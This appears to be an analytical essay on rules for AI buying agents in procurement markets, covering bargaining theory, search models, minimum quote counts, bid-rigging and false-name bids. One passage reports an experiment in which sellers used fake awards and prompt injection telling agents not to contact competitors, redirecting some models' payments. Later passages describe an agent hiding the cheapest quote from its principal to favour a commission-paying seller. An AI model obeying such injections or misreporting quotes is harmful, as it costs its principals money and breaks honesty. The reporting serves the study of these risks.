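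That figure overstates what trading achieves, because welfare includes what the item is worth to a seller who keeps it. In the uniform case, efficient trade gives a welfare of 2/3 and the fixed price gives 5/8, which is 94% of the maximum. But the fixed price achieves only 75% of the maximum gain from trading. This second measure seems better for procurement, since a supplier that doesn't make the part only avoids a cost.

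No fixed price can guarantee any constant fraction of the gain from trading across all markets. Suppose a marketplace sells ten products at one price, where the first costs 10 to make and is worth 15 to buyers, the second costs 20 and is worth 25, and so on. Any single price falls within at most one of these ranges, so at least nine products go unsold. An actual market would set ten prices, but the same problem can arise within a single product if ceilings and costs vary in ways that only the agents can see. Babaioff and colleagues cite a result that if the median ceiling is above the median cost, any price between the two achieves at least half of the efficient gain. The best procedure that is truthful only in the Bayesian sense achieves at least half in any market where the agents' figures are independent.

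The paper's new result concerns money burning, which means charging the buyer more than the supplier receives and giving the difference to neither. This is purely wasteful in rules that don't randomise. But a rule that varies the probability of trade with the traders' reports can use the extra payments to keep both sides truthful at many price levels. In some markets this leaves both traders better off than any fixed price would, by an arbitrarily large factor. It still can't guarantee a constant fraction of the efficient gain.

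### Where the premises fail

The theorem applies only when the range of possible costs overlaps the range of possible ceilings. If everyone knows that suppliers' costs are below 70 and buyers' ceilings are above 90, a fixed price of 80 is efficient and neither side can gain by misreporting. A fixed price can also be efficient when the ranges overlap, if only a few values are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Many routine purchases may be closer to these cases than to the uniform case, so the theorem matters most when margins are thin and neither side is sure a worthwhile trade exists.

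The proof also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much it has already spent. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and finds that efficient trade is sometimes possible. This matters for a household buying a house, but probably not for a firm buying a replacement part.

A larger gap is that the theorem concerns one buyer and one seller. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes McAfee's way around the theorem when there are more traders, which is to drop the least valuable trade and use its bids to set prices for the rest. Suppose two buyers have ceilings of 120 and 100 and two suppliers have costs of 40 and 60. The market drops the buyer at 100 and the supplier at 60. The other buyer then pays 100 and the other supplier receives 60, so neither can improve its price by lying. The dropped pair loses a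 surplus of 40, and the market collects another 40. One lost trade hardly matters among a thousand pairs, and many papers cited in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* show that trade becomes efficient as buyers and sellers multiply. But when there is only one pair, the market drops the only trade. A firm that asks several suppliers for a specific part is in between, and a minimum comparison count works by moving it away from the one-to-one case.

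Correlation between the two parties' figures may help in a particular market where the designer knows how they are related, but it is not a general solution. If both the ceiling and the cost depend on the price of steel, each party's figure is evidence about the other's, and a coordinator could penalise reports that don't fit together. According to Babaioff and colleagues, however, no truthful procedure with a balanced budget guarantees a constant fraction of the efficient gain when figures may be correlated, although some do when they are independent. It is not known whether procedures that collect more than they pay out could do better.

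A further premise is that if the rule produces no trade, the negotiation is over. When a buyer with a ceiling of 120 bids 93 and a supplier with a cost of 90 asks 100, they don't trade, but anyone who knows their strategies can work out from these prices that a deal was possible. Both sides would like to try again, and if they expect another round, they have less reason to bid seriously in this one. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* models negotiations in which neither side can commit to stopping. The parties often do trade in the end, but they lose some of the deal's value through delay. Software could make a refusal final more credibly than a human negotiator could, provided that the agents can't reopen the matter elsewhere.

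Finally, agents may not optimise. If both parties report truthfully in the double auction, they reach the full 1/6, which the theorem rules out only for agents that play best replies. If only the supplier is honest, the buyer's best bid is (2/3)m, which raises the buyer's expected gain from 1/12 to 1/9 but lowers the supplier's from 1/12 to 1/27 and the total from 1/6 to 4/27. Compared with a market where both figures are public and the parties split the surplus equally, this is exploitation even by the strict definition. Two honest agents can therefore exceed the theorem's limit, but a dishonest agent can easily exploit either one. How truthfully LLM agents report depends partly on their instructions.

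Experiments provide suggestive but indirect evidence, since they use free bargaining rather than a fixed price or a sealed double auction. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* ran 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025, a third of them with no possible deal. The most successful model opened far from its own limit and then conceded, and it had both the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. Theory predicts that exaggeration reduces trades in the uniform case, so these models were apparently not all playing best replies. The trade-off did appear when the researchers trained smaller models. Imitating good negotiation transcripts roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals, and reinforcement learning then restored deals but lowered the share. The theorem is probably a better guide to agents under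 strong pressure to perform than to off-the-shelf models.

### A guarantee when only the supplier's cost is hidden

Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025), in *Procurement without Priors*, offer a more encouraging result about simple fixed rules. They consider a buyer that knows what each quantity is worth to it but has no idea of the supplier's costs, not even the odds. The buyer commits to paying a constant share z of its utility u(q) for whatever quantity q the supplier chooses to deliver:

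t(q) = z·u(q).

Suppose q units are worth u(q) = 2√q to the buyer, the buyer offers to pay half of that value, and each unit costs the supplier 0.1. Efficient trade would be 100 units, worth 20 to the buyer and costing the supplier 10, for a surplus of 10. The supplier instead maximises its own profit, √q − 0.1q, by delivering 25 units. These are worth 10 to the buyer, which pays 5 and keeps 5. The supplier spends 2.5 and keeps 2.5. If the unit cost doubles to 0.2, all these amounts of money halve, but the buyer still gets 50% of the efficient surplus and the supplier 25%.

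The theorem covers utilities of the form u(q) = q^σ/σ, where σ is between 0 and 1 and a higher σ means that demand responds more strongly to price. With a constant cost per unit, the best share to offer is z = σ. The buyer is then guaranteed a fraction σ^(σ/(1−σ)) of the efficient surplus, whatever the cost. This fraction falls from 1 to 1/e, or about 37%, as σ rises from 0 to 1. No other payment rule guarantees the buyer more. Together, the buyer and supplier get at least 2/e, or about 74%, of the efficient surplus.

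The guarantee weakens if unit costs can rise with quantity. The worst case is a supplier that can deliver the first units at no cost, perhaps from old stock, and pays a constant amount for each further unit. The efficient surplus includes the value of those free units, but the supplier keeps its payment for them as profit. With u(q) = 2√q, the best share and the guarantee both drop to about 41%. In general the guarantee is roughly 1 − σ, so it approaches zero as σ approaches 1.

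None of this contradicts Myerson and Satterthwaite, because only one side has private information. Even full efficiency is possible here. If the buyer pays its entire utility, the supplier chooses the efficient quantity and keeps the whole surplus. Paying the constant share is a compromise between paying the entire utility and paying so little that the supplier delivers almost nothing.

The result also requires that the quantity traded can shrink when costs are high. For a single replacement part worth 120, a half share is a take-it-or-leave-it price of 60, which a supplier with a cost of 70 refuses. At any price below 120, a worthwhile trade fails if the supplier's cost lies between that price and 120, so the guaranteed fraction is zero. Bergemann and colleagues cite a related result for a seller who knows only that a buyer's value lies between 1 and h. The best guarantee is 1/(1 + ln h),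 which is 30% if the highest possible value is ten times the lowest and 18% if it is a hundred times.

Making the constant share a market rule would create another problem. A buyer that chooses the rule for itself has no reason to misstate its own utility, but a buying agent required to pay suppliers half of what the goods were worth to its principal would gain by understating that worth. Both sides' limits would then be hidden again, and the theorem would apply whenever neither side could be sure of a deal.

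## How a minimum number of comparisons lowers prices

When a buyer deals with a single supplier, the price depends on how the two agents bargain and what each of them knows. Requiring the buyer to compare a minimum number of suppliers can lower the price in two ways. The buyer is more likely to find one of the cheap offers that already exist, and suppliers that expect the buyer to compare have a reason to offer lower prices. A buyer gets the first benefit even if nobody else compares, but the second depends on what most buyers do, so it is the stronger reason for a rule that binds all of them.

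### Finding a cheaper offer

Suppose suppliers' prices for the replacement part lie evenly between 60 and 120, and the buyer's agent asks n suppliers at random. A single quote exceeds a price p with probability (120 − p)/60, so all n exceed it with probability ((120 − p)/60)ⁿ. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected lowest quote:

60 + ∫₆₀¹²⁰ ((120 − p)/60)ⁿ dp = 60 + 60/(n + 1).

| Quotes | Expected lowest quote | Chance of a quote below 70 |
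|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 17% |
| 2 | 80 | 31% |
| 3 | 75 | 42% |
| 5 | 70 | 60% |
| 10 | 65.5 | 84% |

The second quote saves 10 on average, the third 5, the fourth 3 and the fifth 2. These savings come entirely from the spread of prices. If all suppliers charged between 85 and 95, the average price would still be 90, but a second quote would save less than 2.

### How suppliers react

The calculation takes suppliers' prices as given. In *A Model of Price Adjustment*, Diamond (1971) asked what prices sellers would choose if buyers had to visit shops one at a time to learn their prices. Suppose every supplier charges 80 and getting another quote takes time and effort worth 2 to the buyer. A buyer with one quote would accept 81, because finding 80 elsewhere would save only 1. Each supplier can therefore charge 81. Once they all do, buyers expect 81 and would accept 82, and so on until the price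 reaches 120, the most that buyers will pay. This happens however many suppliers there are, and even if getting another quote takes almost no time or effort.

Diamond warned that this result depends heavily on his assumptions, including that a shop's past prices don't affect how many customers visit it. If low prices attracted more customers later, he expected prices to settle somewhat lower, though still above the competitive level. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe online price listings where the gap between the two lowest prices was 22% for products with two sellers and 3.5% for products with 17, whereas there would be no gap in Diamond's model.

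In *Equilibrium Price Dispersion*, Burdett and Judd (1983) let some buyers see more than one price. They assumed many sellers with the same cost, and found that the outcome depends on q₁, the share of buyers that see only one price. If q₁ is 1, every seller charges the monopoly price, as in Diamond's model. If q₁ is 0, every buyer compares at least two sellers and the price falls to cost. At any higher price, a seller could slightly undercut the others and win every buyer that had asked it for a quote.

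If q₁ lies between 0 and 1, sellers charge different prices. With a cost of 40 and a ceiling of 120, a supplier that asks 120 sells only to buyers with no other quote, and earns 80 from each of them. Every price in use has to be equally profitable, since otherwise suppliers would switch to a better one. It follows that suppliers earn 80q₁ per buyer on average, and the average price paid is

40 + 80q₁.

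If half of the buyers see one quote and half see two, the average price paid is 80. Buyers with two quotes pay about 76, and those with one pay about 84. Buyers who don't compare also benefit, because suppliers can't tell the two groups apart and have to price for both. If only 10% of buyers see a single quote, the average falls to 48. For a given share of single-quote buyers (q₁), the average is the same whether the others collect two quotes or ten. Limiting exemptions from the rule therefore matters more than requiring many quotes, at least if suppliers have similar costs.

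Burdett and Judd prove that if each quote costs something and buyers choose how many to collect, prices never settle at the competitive level, which is the suppliers' cost. If every supplier charged that cost, 40, a second quote would save nothing, so buyers would stop at one and suppliers would raise their prices. The monopoly price of 120 can always persist, because a second quote also saves nothing when every supplier charges 120. If quotes are cheap enough, the market can also settle on a range of prices in between. Software that makes comparison cheaper might therefore lower prices considerably without bringing them down to cost, while a rule requiring every buyer to collect a minimum number of quotes could bring them down to cost.

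Once the rule has brought every price down to 40, each buyer would save money by skipping the second quote. Buying agents would therefore have an incentive to get the required number of quotes as cheaply as possible, even if some of those quotes involve no real competition.

Attracting more sellers is not a reliable substitute for a minimum number of comparisons. *Nonsequential Search Equilibrium with Search Cost Heterogeneity* (Moraga-González, Sándor and Wildenbeest, 2016) extends the model to any number of sellers and to buyers whose search costs differ. In its numerical results, additional sellers lower the average price if buyers have similar search costs, but raise it if those costs vary widely.

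### One more supplier or a better negotiator

Suppliers usually have different costs, which the buyer can't see. The buyer could bargain harder or find another supplier. Bulow and Klemperer (1996) compared these options in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*. They mainly discuss the sale of a company but note that the result also applies to procurement.

In a procurement version of their simplest example, the buyer's ceiling is 120 and each supplier's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 120. A buyer with one supplier and all the bargaining power does best with a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 80. The supplier accepts half the time, so the buyer's expected gain is 20. A second buyer has no bargaining power but has two suppliers, which undercut each other until one drops out. It pays the higher of their two costs, which averages about 93, so its expected gain is about 27. The second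 buyer pays more on average when it trades, but it gains more overall because it always gets the part.

Bulow and Klemperer prove that a simple auction with N + 1 bidders beats the best possible negotiation with N. Their proof relies on standard assumptions, including that bidders are alike in advance, are not averse to risk and have independent private information. The result is useful for automated purchasing because a principal can count suppliers fairly easily, while participants in Project Deal couldn't tell a strong agent from a weak one.

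The extra supplier has to be able to sell at a profit below the buyer's ceiling. Otherwise the first supplier faces no competition and can charge 120. In the example, the buyer gains 26.7 if the second supplier is a serious competitor, and 20 from optimal bargaining with one supplier. Adding the second supplier therefore does at least as well on average only if there is at least a 75% chance that it is a serious competitor, since 0.75 × 26.7 is 20.

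Bulow and Klemperer also advise sellers to refuse a high bid if the bidder requires them to stop looking for other bidders. The equivalent in procurement is a discount for buying before getting other quotes. A minimum number of comparisons would prevent agents from accepting such offers.

### What the argument assumes

The case for the rule relies on four premises:

1. The sellers are independent, so each one sets its price without regard to what would suit the others.
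2. The quotes are binding, so the buyer can actually purchase at the price it compared.
3. The goods are comparable, so a lower price means a better deal.
4. The buyer's agent weighs the quotes it collects and chooses the best one.

If these premises hold, requiring more than one quote should lower prices through both effects. The first premise fails if the sellers have the same owner or coordinate their prices. The third fails if sellers can make their goods hard to compare, for example by moving part of the price into fees.

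The second premise matters because, once the buyer has turned the other suppliers away, the remaining one could raise its price without facing competition. But first quotes don't have to be final. *Equilibrium Behavior in a Model of Multilateral Negotiations* (Thomas, 2010) analyses a buyer that collects initial offers from suppliers with private costs, then uses the competing offers to negotiate better ones. The expected price is the same as in an auction where each supplier submits one price and the cheapest wins. However, a buyer that can't commit not to haggle may suffer costly delays, and greater patience can even weaken its position. A market could therefore let suppliers improve their quotes until a deadline, but never worsen them.

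### Whether agents weigh the quotes they collect

Experiments with LLM agents can test the fourth premise more directly than the others. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one. No rule requires these agents to collect a minimum number of offers, so the experiment is direct evidence of how agents compare offers but only indirect evidence of what such a rule would do.

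The agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues say that responding first gave businesses an advantage of 10 to 30 times, but the smallest ratio was 4.5, in the contractor market, where GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

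These percentages show that an agent without a minimum count often stops comparing very early, which is a reason to require one. They don't measure how much money the customers lost, because a customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first of several equally good proposals. The rule would stop an agent from paying before it had enough offers. It would help less if the agent still favored the first offer after receiving them all, and the experiment doesn't show whether agents favored the first offer or just didn't wait for others.

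Another test by Bansal and colleagues suggests that impatience may be a large part of the problem. They gave agents a list of three identical businesses and varied only the order. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Only the small model Qwen3-4B had a severe bias, choosing the third business 57.1% of the time with restaurants and 66.7% with contractors. If stronger models can choose from a list without favoring a position, a marketplace could hold back proposals until the required number had arrived, then show them to the agent together. This would need its own test, though, because choosing a business to contact is a different task from choosing an offer.

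Giving agents more options did not improve their choices. Bansal and colleagues compared agents that received three search results with agents that received 100, in a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants. They measured consumer welfare, the total value that customers got from their purchases minus what they paid. With 100 results, welfare was 4.3% lower for GPT-4o, 44% lower for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% lower for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better results.

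This result doesn't show that collecting more quotes harms buyers, because a search result is only a business that the agent may contact, and many of the additional businesses didn't offer what the customer wanted. The welfare measure assigns no value to a meal without the requested outdoor seating, so welfare can fall sharply even if prices don't rise. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome. The comparison count should therefore include only sellers that can meet the request, which makes the fourth premise depend partly on the third.

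Each additional seller also has a chance to mislead the agent. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses advertise fake awards or invented customer numbers, or warn about food poisoning at competitors. Others hid instructions to the agent in ordinary text, a technique called prompt injection. In the strongest version, a restaurant claimed that its competitors were closed or under criminal investigation and told agents not to contact them.

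Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although Gemini was vulnerable to the strongest injection in the restaurant market. Injections often redirected all payments by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to the manipulative business, and fake awards and popularity claims also worked on the last two. Requiring more comparisons gives a vulnerable agent more competing prices but also more chances to meet a dishonest seller, and a single successful injection can make all the other quotes irrelevant. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may differ in both their vulnerability to manipulation and their first-proposal bias.

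### Choosing the number

Quotes take time and computing power, and sellers have to prepare them. Burdett and Judd's buyers minimise the cost of the quotes plus the expected lowest price. If each quote costs the buyer 4 and prices lie evenly between 60 and 120, the total is

4n + 60 + 60/(n + 1),

or 94, 88, 87, 88 and 90 for one to five quotes. The buyer would choose three. A rule requiring five would cost it 3 more per purchase unless it also led suppliers to lower their prices.

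This buyer has to decide on the number of quotes in advance. Sarne (2012), in *Competitive Shopbots-Mediated Markets*, distinguishes this from sequential search, in which the buyer asks one seller at a time and can stop whenever it likes. With the same prices and costs, a sequential buyer should accept any quote below about 82 and otherwise continue, which gives an expected total cost of about 82 as well. If the market requires three quotes, the total rises to about 85, even if the buyer can keep searching after the third. The extra cost comes from purchases where the first quote is already excellent but the buyer has to collect two more. The rule is worthwhile for sequential buyers like this one only if it lowers suppliers' prices by at least 3.

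A minimum has a different effect if the agent doesn't share the buyer's interests. Sarne analyses comparison agents that are free for buyers and earn a fixed fee from the seller for each completed purchase. Such an agent pays for every query itself, so it searches less than an agent the buyer controls, and sellers keep more of the surplus. A minimum number of comparisons would make it search more. It is less certain that this would help buyers, because the free agent saves them the cost of searching and can leave them better off overall. Sarne also takes sellers' prices as fixed, which leaves out the main benefit of comparison, that it leads sellers to lower their prices.

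Requiring more quotes also raises suppliers' costs. If a quote costs a supplier 4 to prepare and the buyer asks five suppliers that are equally likely to win, each has to earn 20 per sale to cover its quoting. With three suppliers, each has to earn 12. The difference of 8 is more than the 5 that the fourth and fifth quotes save the buyer on average. This cost is negligible for a standard part with an automatic price list, but for custom work it could easily outweigh the savings from extra quotes.

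*Parallelism or Concession?* treats how many sellers to negotiate with and the highest price to pay as one decision. A retailer has already accepted a customer's order and needs one unit from any of 20 sellers. It starts all its negotiations at once, with the same price cap for each. Prices are scaled so that the sellers' lowest acceptable prices average 100, spread evenly between 48 and 152. On that scale, the order is worth 140 to the retailer. Failing to fill it costs 20, each negotiation costs 1, and each acceptance beyond the first costs 5 to cancel.

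By contacting more sellers, the retailer can concede less to each of them. With only one negotiation, the best cap is about 104, which 54% of sellers would accept. The retailer does best by negotiating with 13 sellers and lowering the cap to about 65. Each seller then has only a 16% chance of accepting, but the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.84¹³, or about 90%.

Each additional negotiation adds geometrically less value, because it only matters if all the others fail. At a cap of 65, the second seller adds about 12 to the retailer's expected profit and the thirteenth adds about 0.2, while a fourteenth would reduce it. Even with thirteen sellers, the best number, the retailer has to cancel about 1.2 surplus acceptances per order on average. These cancellations are a bigger problem if acceptances are legally binding.

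Across the paper's 1,944 combinations of market conditions, the best number of negotiations averaged about seven. Contacting every available seller achieved 86% of the gain possible from choosing the number and the cap freely, while contacting only one achieved 61%. These combinations weren't chosen to match how often they occur in real markets, so the results don't establish that contacting too many sellers is generally a smaller mistake than contacting too few. A buyer that had to contact every seller or none also cancelled 10.9% of its orders without trying to fill them. A high minimum could similarly make small purchases not worth the effort.

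The best number of sellers to contact also depends on whether their prices are independent. In a market with somewhat more varied prices, the paper modeled sellers' lowest acceptable prices as strongly correlated, as they might be if all the sellers bought from the same manufacturer. When a retailer wrongly assumed independence and contacted 14 sellers, its expected profit fell from 52 to 4. By contacting only four and offering them a higher price, it could raise its expected profit to 17. Later quotes contain little new information, even though the sellers don't collude, because a shortage that makes one seller refuse probably affects the others. A rule requiring more than four comparisons would prevent the retailer from making this adjustment.

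The model doesn't include LLM agents or sellers that adapt their prices to the number of competitors. It also gives the buyer only one attempt. If the buyer could easily try again after a refusal, it would do at least as well by contacting sellers one at a time.

The best minimum number of quotes therefore depends on the market. If suppliers have similar costs, two genuine quotes from independent sellers are enough for competition, and a third mainly guards against one of them not being genuine. A higher minimum makes more sense if prices vary widely and quotes take little time or money to get.

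### Whether protection discourages voluntary comparison

Rules that protect buyers can also give them less reason to compare. Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou (2009), in *Consumer Protection and the Incentive to Become Informed*, find that if consumers must spend time or money to get information, a price cap can discourage them from learning about the best deals. Prices may then rise for both informed and uninformed consumers. Fershtman and Fishman, in *The 'perverse' effects of wage and price controls in search markets*, also conclude that price ceilings can raise consumer prices.

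Burdett and Judd's model helps explain how this could happen. Suppose that 25% of buyers see only one price and the rest see two. With a supplier cost of 40 and a price ceiling of 120, buyers pay 60 on average. Lowering the ceiling to 100 makes it less risky to accept the first quote. If the share of buyers who do so rises to 50%, the average price becomes 40 + 60 × 0.5, or 70. Buyers with one quote now pay about 73 instead of 66, and those with two pay 67 instead of 58. A second quote now saves about 6 instead of 8, which is consistent with fewer buyers finding it worthwhile.

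Some field evidence supports the first part of this mechanism. Esplin, Davis and colleagues (2020) studied Australia's cap on retail electricity prices and found that the range of offers narrowed, which reduced the return from shopping around by 2.3%, or $37 a year on average. In their model, the change comes from suppliers withdrawing their cheapest offers. The estimate concerns households and a price cap, so it applies to negotiating agents only by analogy.

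A minimum comparison count doesn't have the same effect, because it requires agents to compare suppliers, which a price cap discourages. But agents may treat the minimum as sufficient. If the rule has made prices more similar, an agent that would have asked five suppliers may stop at three, since the fourth and fifth quotes now save less. This does little harm if the three suppliers are independent. But if two of them have the same owner, the agent is comparing only two independent sellers, when without the rule it might have compared four.

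## Comparisons that meet the count without real competition

A buying agent can collect every quote that a rule requires and still pay 119 for a part that costs 40 to make. Someone who checks only the number of quotes can't tell whether the sellers were independent or whether they were trying to win. Public buyers have worked under similar rules for decades. Most of the evidence about meeting a quote requirement only on paper comes from them, so it applies to software agents by analogy.

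EU law has a rule of this kind. Under Article 65 of the 2014 public procurement directive (2014/24/EU), a buyer that limits how many firms it invites must invite at least five to a restricted procedure, which involves no negotiation, and at least three to a competitive procedure with negotiation. The number must also be "sufficient to ensure genuine competition". If too few firms qualify, the buyer may continue with those that do. The rule on invitations is weaker than a minimum comparison count, because a buyer that invites three firms to negotiate and receives only one bid still meets it. The genuine competition requirement addresses that gap, but it is much harder to check than the number of invitations.

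### Cover quotes

A contractor invited to bid on a job it doesn't want may worry that the buyer will drop it from the list if it declines. It can instead ask a rival what price would be safely too high and submit that. This bid, called a cover quote, makes the rival's offer look as if it had faced competition.

In September 2009, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the UK's competition authority, fined 103 construction companies £129.2 million for rigging bids on 199 tenders between 2000 and 2006. They rigged the bids largely through cover quotes, according to a later evaluation for the OFT. According to Construction Briefing, the affected projects were worth over £200 million and included schools, universities and hospitals.

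A firm that submits a cover quote stays on the list and avoids the work of preparing a real bid. Mondaq's *OFT fines 103 construction companies for breach of competition law* reports that contractors argued this was their aim and that they didn't intend to overcharge. But the winner also gains, because it knows that an apparent rival isn't competing. In 11 of the tenders, every bid except the lowest was a cover quote. In six cases the winner paid losing firms up to £60,000 in compensation, using false invoices, according to The Independent's *Builders fined £129m for rigging contract bids*.

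The effect on the price depends on how many real competitors remain. In the earlier example, suppliers' costs are spread evenly between 40 and 120, and the suppliers undercut each other until only one is left. A buyer with three quotes pays 80 on average if all three suppliers are really competing. If one of the quotes is a cover quote, the average rises to about 93, and if two are, the remaining supplier can charge 120.

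A checker sees quotes from real firms with different owners, and a high price doesn't prove that the seller meant to lose. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT) could offer firms a reason to confess, which a buyer usually can't. Construction Briefing reports that 86 of the 103 fined companies received lower penalties because they admitted their involvement before the decision. Bidding to lose was so common that the guidance described in the OFT's *Construction industry in England* cautioned buyers against excluding the fined firms from future tenders.

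The most direct remedy is to let suppliers decline without losing future invitations and require the buyer to ask another supplier when one declines. Suppliers would then have less reason to submit false quotes. Counting a refusal as a quote would do the same, but two refusals and one offer would then satisfy a requirement for three quotes. A market could also require each seller to declare that it set its price independently. The declaration would make it easier to justify a penalty if a false quote came to light, though it wouldn't expose one.

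Saving effort is probably a weaker motive for selling agents, which can often price a standard part with almost no effort. The motive to stay on the list could remain if buying agents rank suppliers by how often they respond. A selling agent that didn't want an order could quote 119 without contacting a rival and be fairly sure of losing. This would weaken competition much as a cover quote does, but without any communication for an investigator to find. It is conjecture that selling agents would do this, since the evidence on cover quotes comes from people.

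### One seller under several names

A supplier that registers in a market twice can quote 119 under one name and 118 under the other. If the rule requires only two quotes, the buying agent may stop there and pay 118. The supplier gains up to the whole surplus, and a checker sees two sellers and a purchase from the cheaper one.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) showed in *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* that a bidder using several identities can defeat even the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which otherwise gives bidders an incentive to bid honestly. Such identities are easy to create on the internet. The paper covers auctions that sell several items at once, but the same thing can happen when a buyer purchases several parts.

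Suppose a buyer needs two different parts. One supplier can make the pair for 100 and another can make it for 120, and both quote honestly for the pair. The first supplier wins and receives 120, the cost of the buyer's next-best option. If the second supplier instead registers under two names and quotes 10 for one part under each, its quotes total 20 and win. The mechanism pays each winning name the lowest total quote available without it, minus the other name's quote, which is 100 − 10 = 90. The second supplier therefore receives 180 for parts that cost it 120. The buyer pays 60 more than it would have with honest quotes, and the less efficient supplier makes the parts.

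Yokoo and colleagues proved that no voluntary auction of several items can always be efficient and also remove every incentive to use false names. When a buyer wants a single part, however, false names don't let a seller charge more once a real rival is quoting against it. They help the seller by supplying the required number of quotes, so the buyer stops before it reaches a real rival.

The same seller can also count twice by accident. Hajaj, Hazon and Sarne (2016), in *Improving Comparison Shopping Agents' Competence through Selective Price Disclosure*, collected prices from five comparison websites and found that the results of any two overlapped by 12% on average. An agent that asks two such websites for quotes may list one shop as two sellers.

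The market must also count only sellers with separate owners and verify who owns them. A deposit for each account would make extra names more expensive, though it would also burden small honest sellers. Yokoo and colleagues' proof applies directly to software because it depends on what a bidder can gain, not on whether the bidder is human. How often selling agents or their principals would use false names is an open question.

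### Specifications only one seller can meet

A buyer can invite three suppliers but describe the part so narrowly that only one of them can deliver it. The buyer might copy the dimensions from that supplier's data sheet, or require delivery in two days when only that supplier has the part in stock. The favoured supplier can then charge almost as much as the buyer will pay. An employee who prefers that supplier gets the choice they wanted, and the firm pays a higher price.

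A checker sees three replies and a technical reason for rejecting two of them. The reason may be valid, since a replacement part has to fit the machine. Article 42 of the EU directive therefore allows some narrow specifications, but bars buyers from naming a particular make or source unless the subject of the contract justifies it. A buyer that can't describe its needs precisely in any other way may name a product, but must add "or equivalent". These rules catch the crudest cases, but a list of dimensions can still exclude every rival without naming a make or source.

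If only one seller can supply the part, the market has to waive the count or block the purchase. Waivers can become routine. The US Government Accountability Office (2004), in *Contract Management*, reviewed Defense Department orders for which buyers were supposed to seek competing offers. Officials had waived competition for nearly half of them, often because the office that needed the work wanted to keep its current contractor. Some waivers may have saved the cost of changing contractors, but an incumbent that expects a waiver has little reason to offer a low price.

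Software could make this problem easier to detect. Before a purchase, a marketplace could compare the specification with its catalogue and report how many sellers can meet it. If only one can, the buyer would have to explain which requirement excludes the others and why it matters, and a person would still have to judge the explanation.

Buying agents might also write narrow specifications that unintentionally favour one seller. If an agent finds a suitable part and then asks other sellers to match that part's description, the first seller's product becomes the standard. The first-proposal bias in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market makes this plausible, but those agents chose among proposals and didn't write specifications, so it remains conjecture.

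### Orders split to stay below a threshold

Collecting quotes isn't worth the trouble for very small purchases, so a market would probably exempt orders below some value. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and a firm needs ten parts at 120 each. A single order for 1,200 would require three quotes, but the buying agent can avoid the requirement by splitting it into two orders for 600. The agent then saves the effort of comparing quotes, and its existing supplier avoids competition.

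Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public buyers choose which firms could bid for contracts below certain values. After the reform, contracts clustered just below the new thresholds. These contracts were more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners, which suggests that some officials were doing more than avoiding paperwork. Buyers could get below a threshold by splitting a contract or by understating its expected value, and the clusters don't show which method each buyer used.

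Each small order looks compliant on its own. Order splitting becomes visible only when a checker adds up related orders or plots many contract values together. Article 5 of the EU directive forbids buyers from subdividing a purchase to escape the directive unless they have objective reasons. A market for agents could add up all purchases of similar goods by the same principal over, say, 30 days and apply the threshold to the total. The total would have to cover all of a principal's agents, because a firm can run several.

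Exemptions also raise prices for buyers that comply. In Burdett and Judd's model, the average price rises from 40 to 64 if 30% of buyers are exempt from the rule and collect only one quote.

Agents have as much incentive as people to split orders, and splitting may take them less effort. An official who splits a contract has to prepare two sets of documents, whereas an agent can place ten orders almost as easily as one. But software also leaves complete records, so a market operator looking for splitting should find it more easily than an auditor with paper files. The Czech evidence isn't enough to determine which effect would be larger.

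### Quotes the principal never sees

An agent can collect the required quotes and then choose which to report. If its provider earns commission from the second-cheapest seller, the agent could gather four quotes and leave out the cheapest. The principal would see three genuine quotes and approve the lowest. The provider and the favoured seller would gain at the principal's expense.

Hajaj and colleagues studied a subtler version, in which the operator of a comparison website is paid by sellers and wants shoppers to buy through the site instead of checking another one. The operator always shows the lowest price the site has found but hides some of the higher ones to convince shoppers that a better price elsewhere is unlikely.

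Suppose the lowest price so far is q and another website would provide N new prices. The expected saving from checking it is

∫₀^q (q − y) f_N(y) dy,

where f_N(y) is the probability density of the lowest of those N prices. A rational shopper checks the other website only if this saving is greater than the cost of doing so. A shopper who doesn't know the market has to estimate f_N from the prices on the first website. Prices spread evenly from 80 to 121 suggest that some sellers might charge less than 80. A list of 80, 118, 119, 120 and 121 suggests that almost everyone charges about 120 and that 80 is a rare bargain.

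If the website must show at least 10 of 30 prices, about 530 million possible selections include the lowest price. Hajaj and colleagues therefore developed a shortcut that considers only the 231 selections made up of the lowest price and a run of consecutive prices. In simulations with rational shoppers and prices based on real listings, the shortcut substantially reduced the amount shoppers could expect to save from another search.

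Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a list of prices and received a bonus of eight cents. They could keep the bonus or exchange it for a second list and any saving they found there. Lists made with the shortcut didn't make people significantly more likely to stop searching, perhaps because a large gap above the lowest price made them suspect that the website had missed something. Showing only a group of the cheapest prices did make them more likely to stop, for all four products tested.

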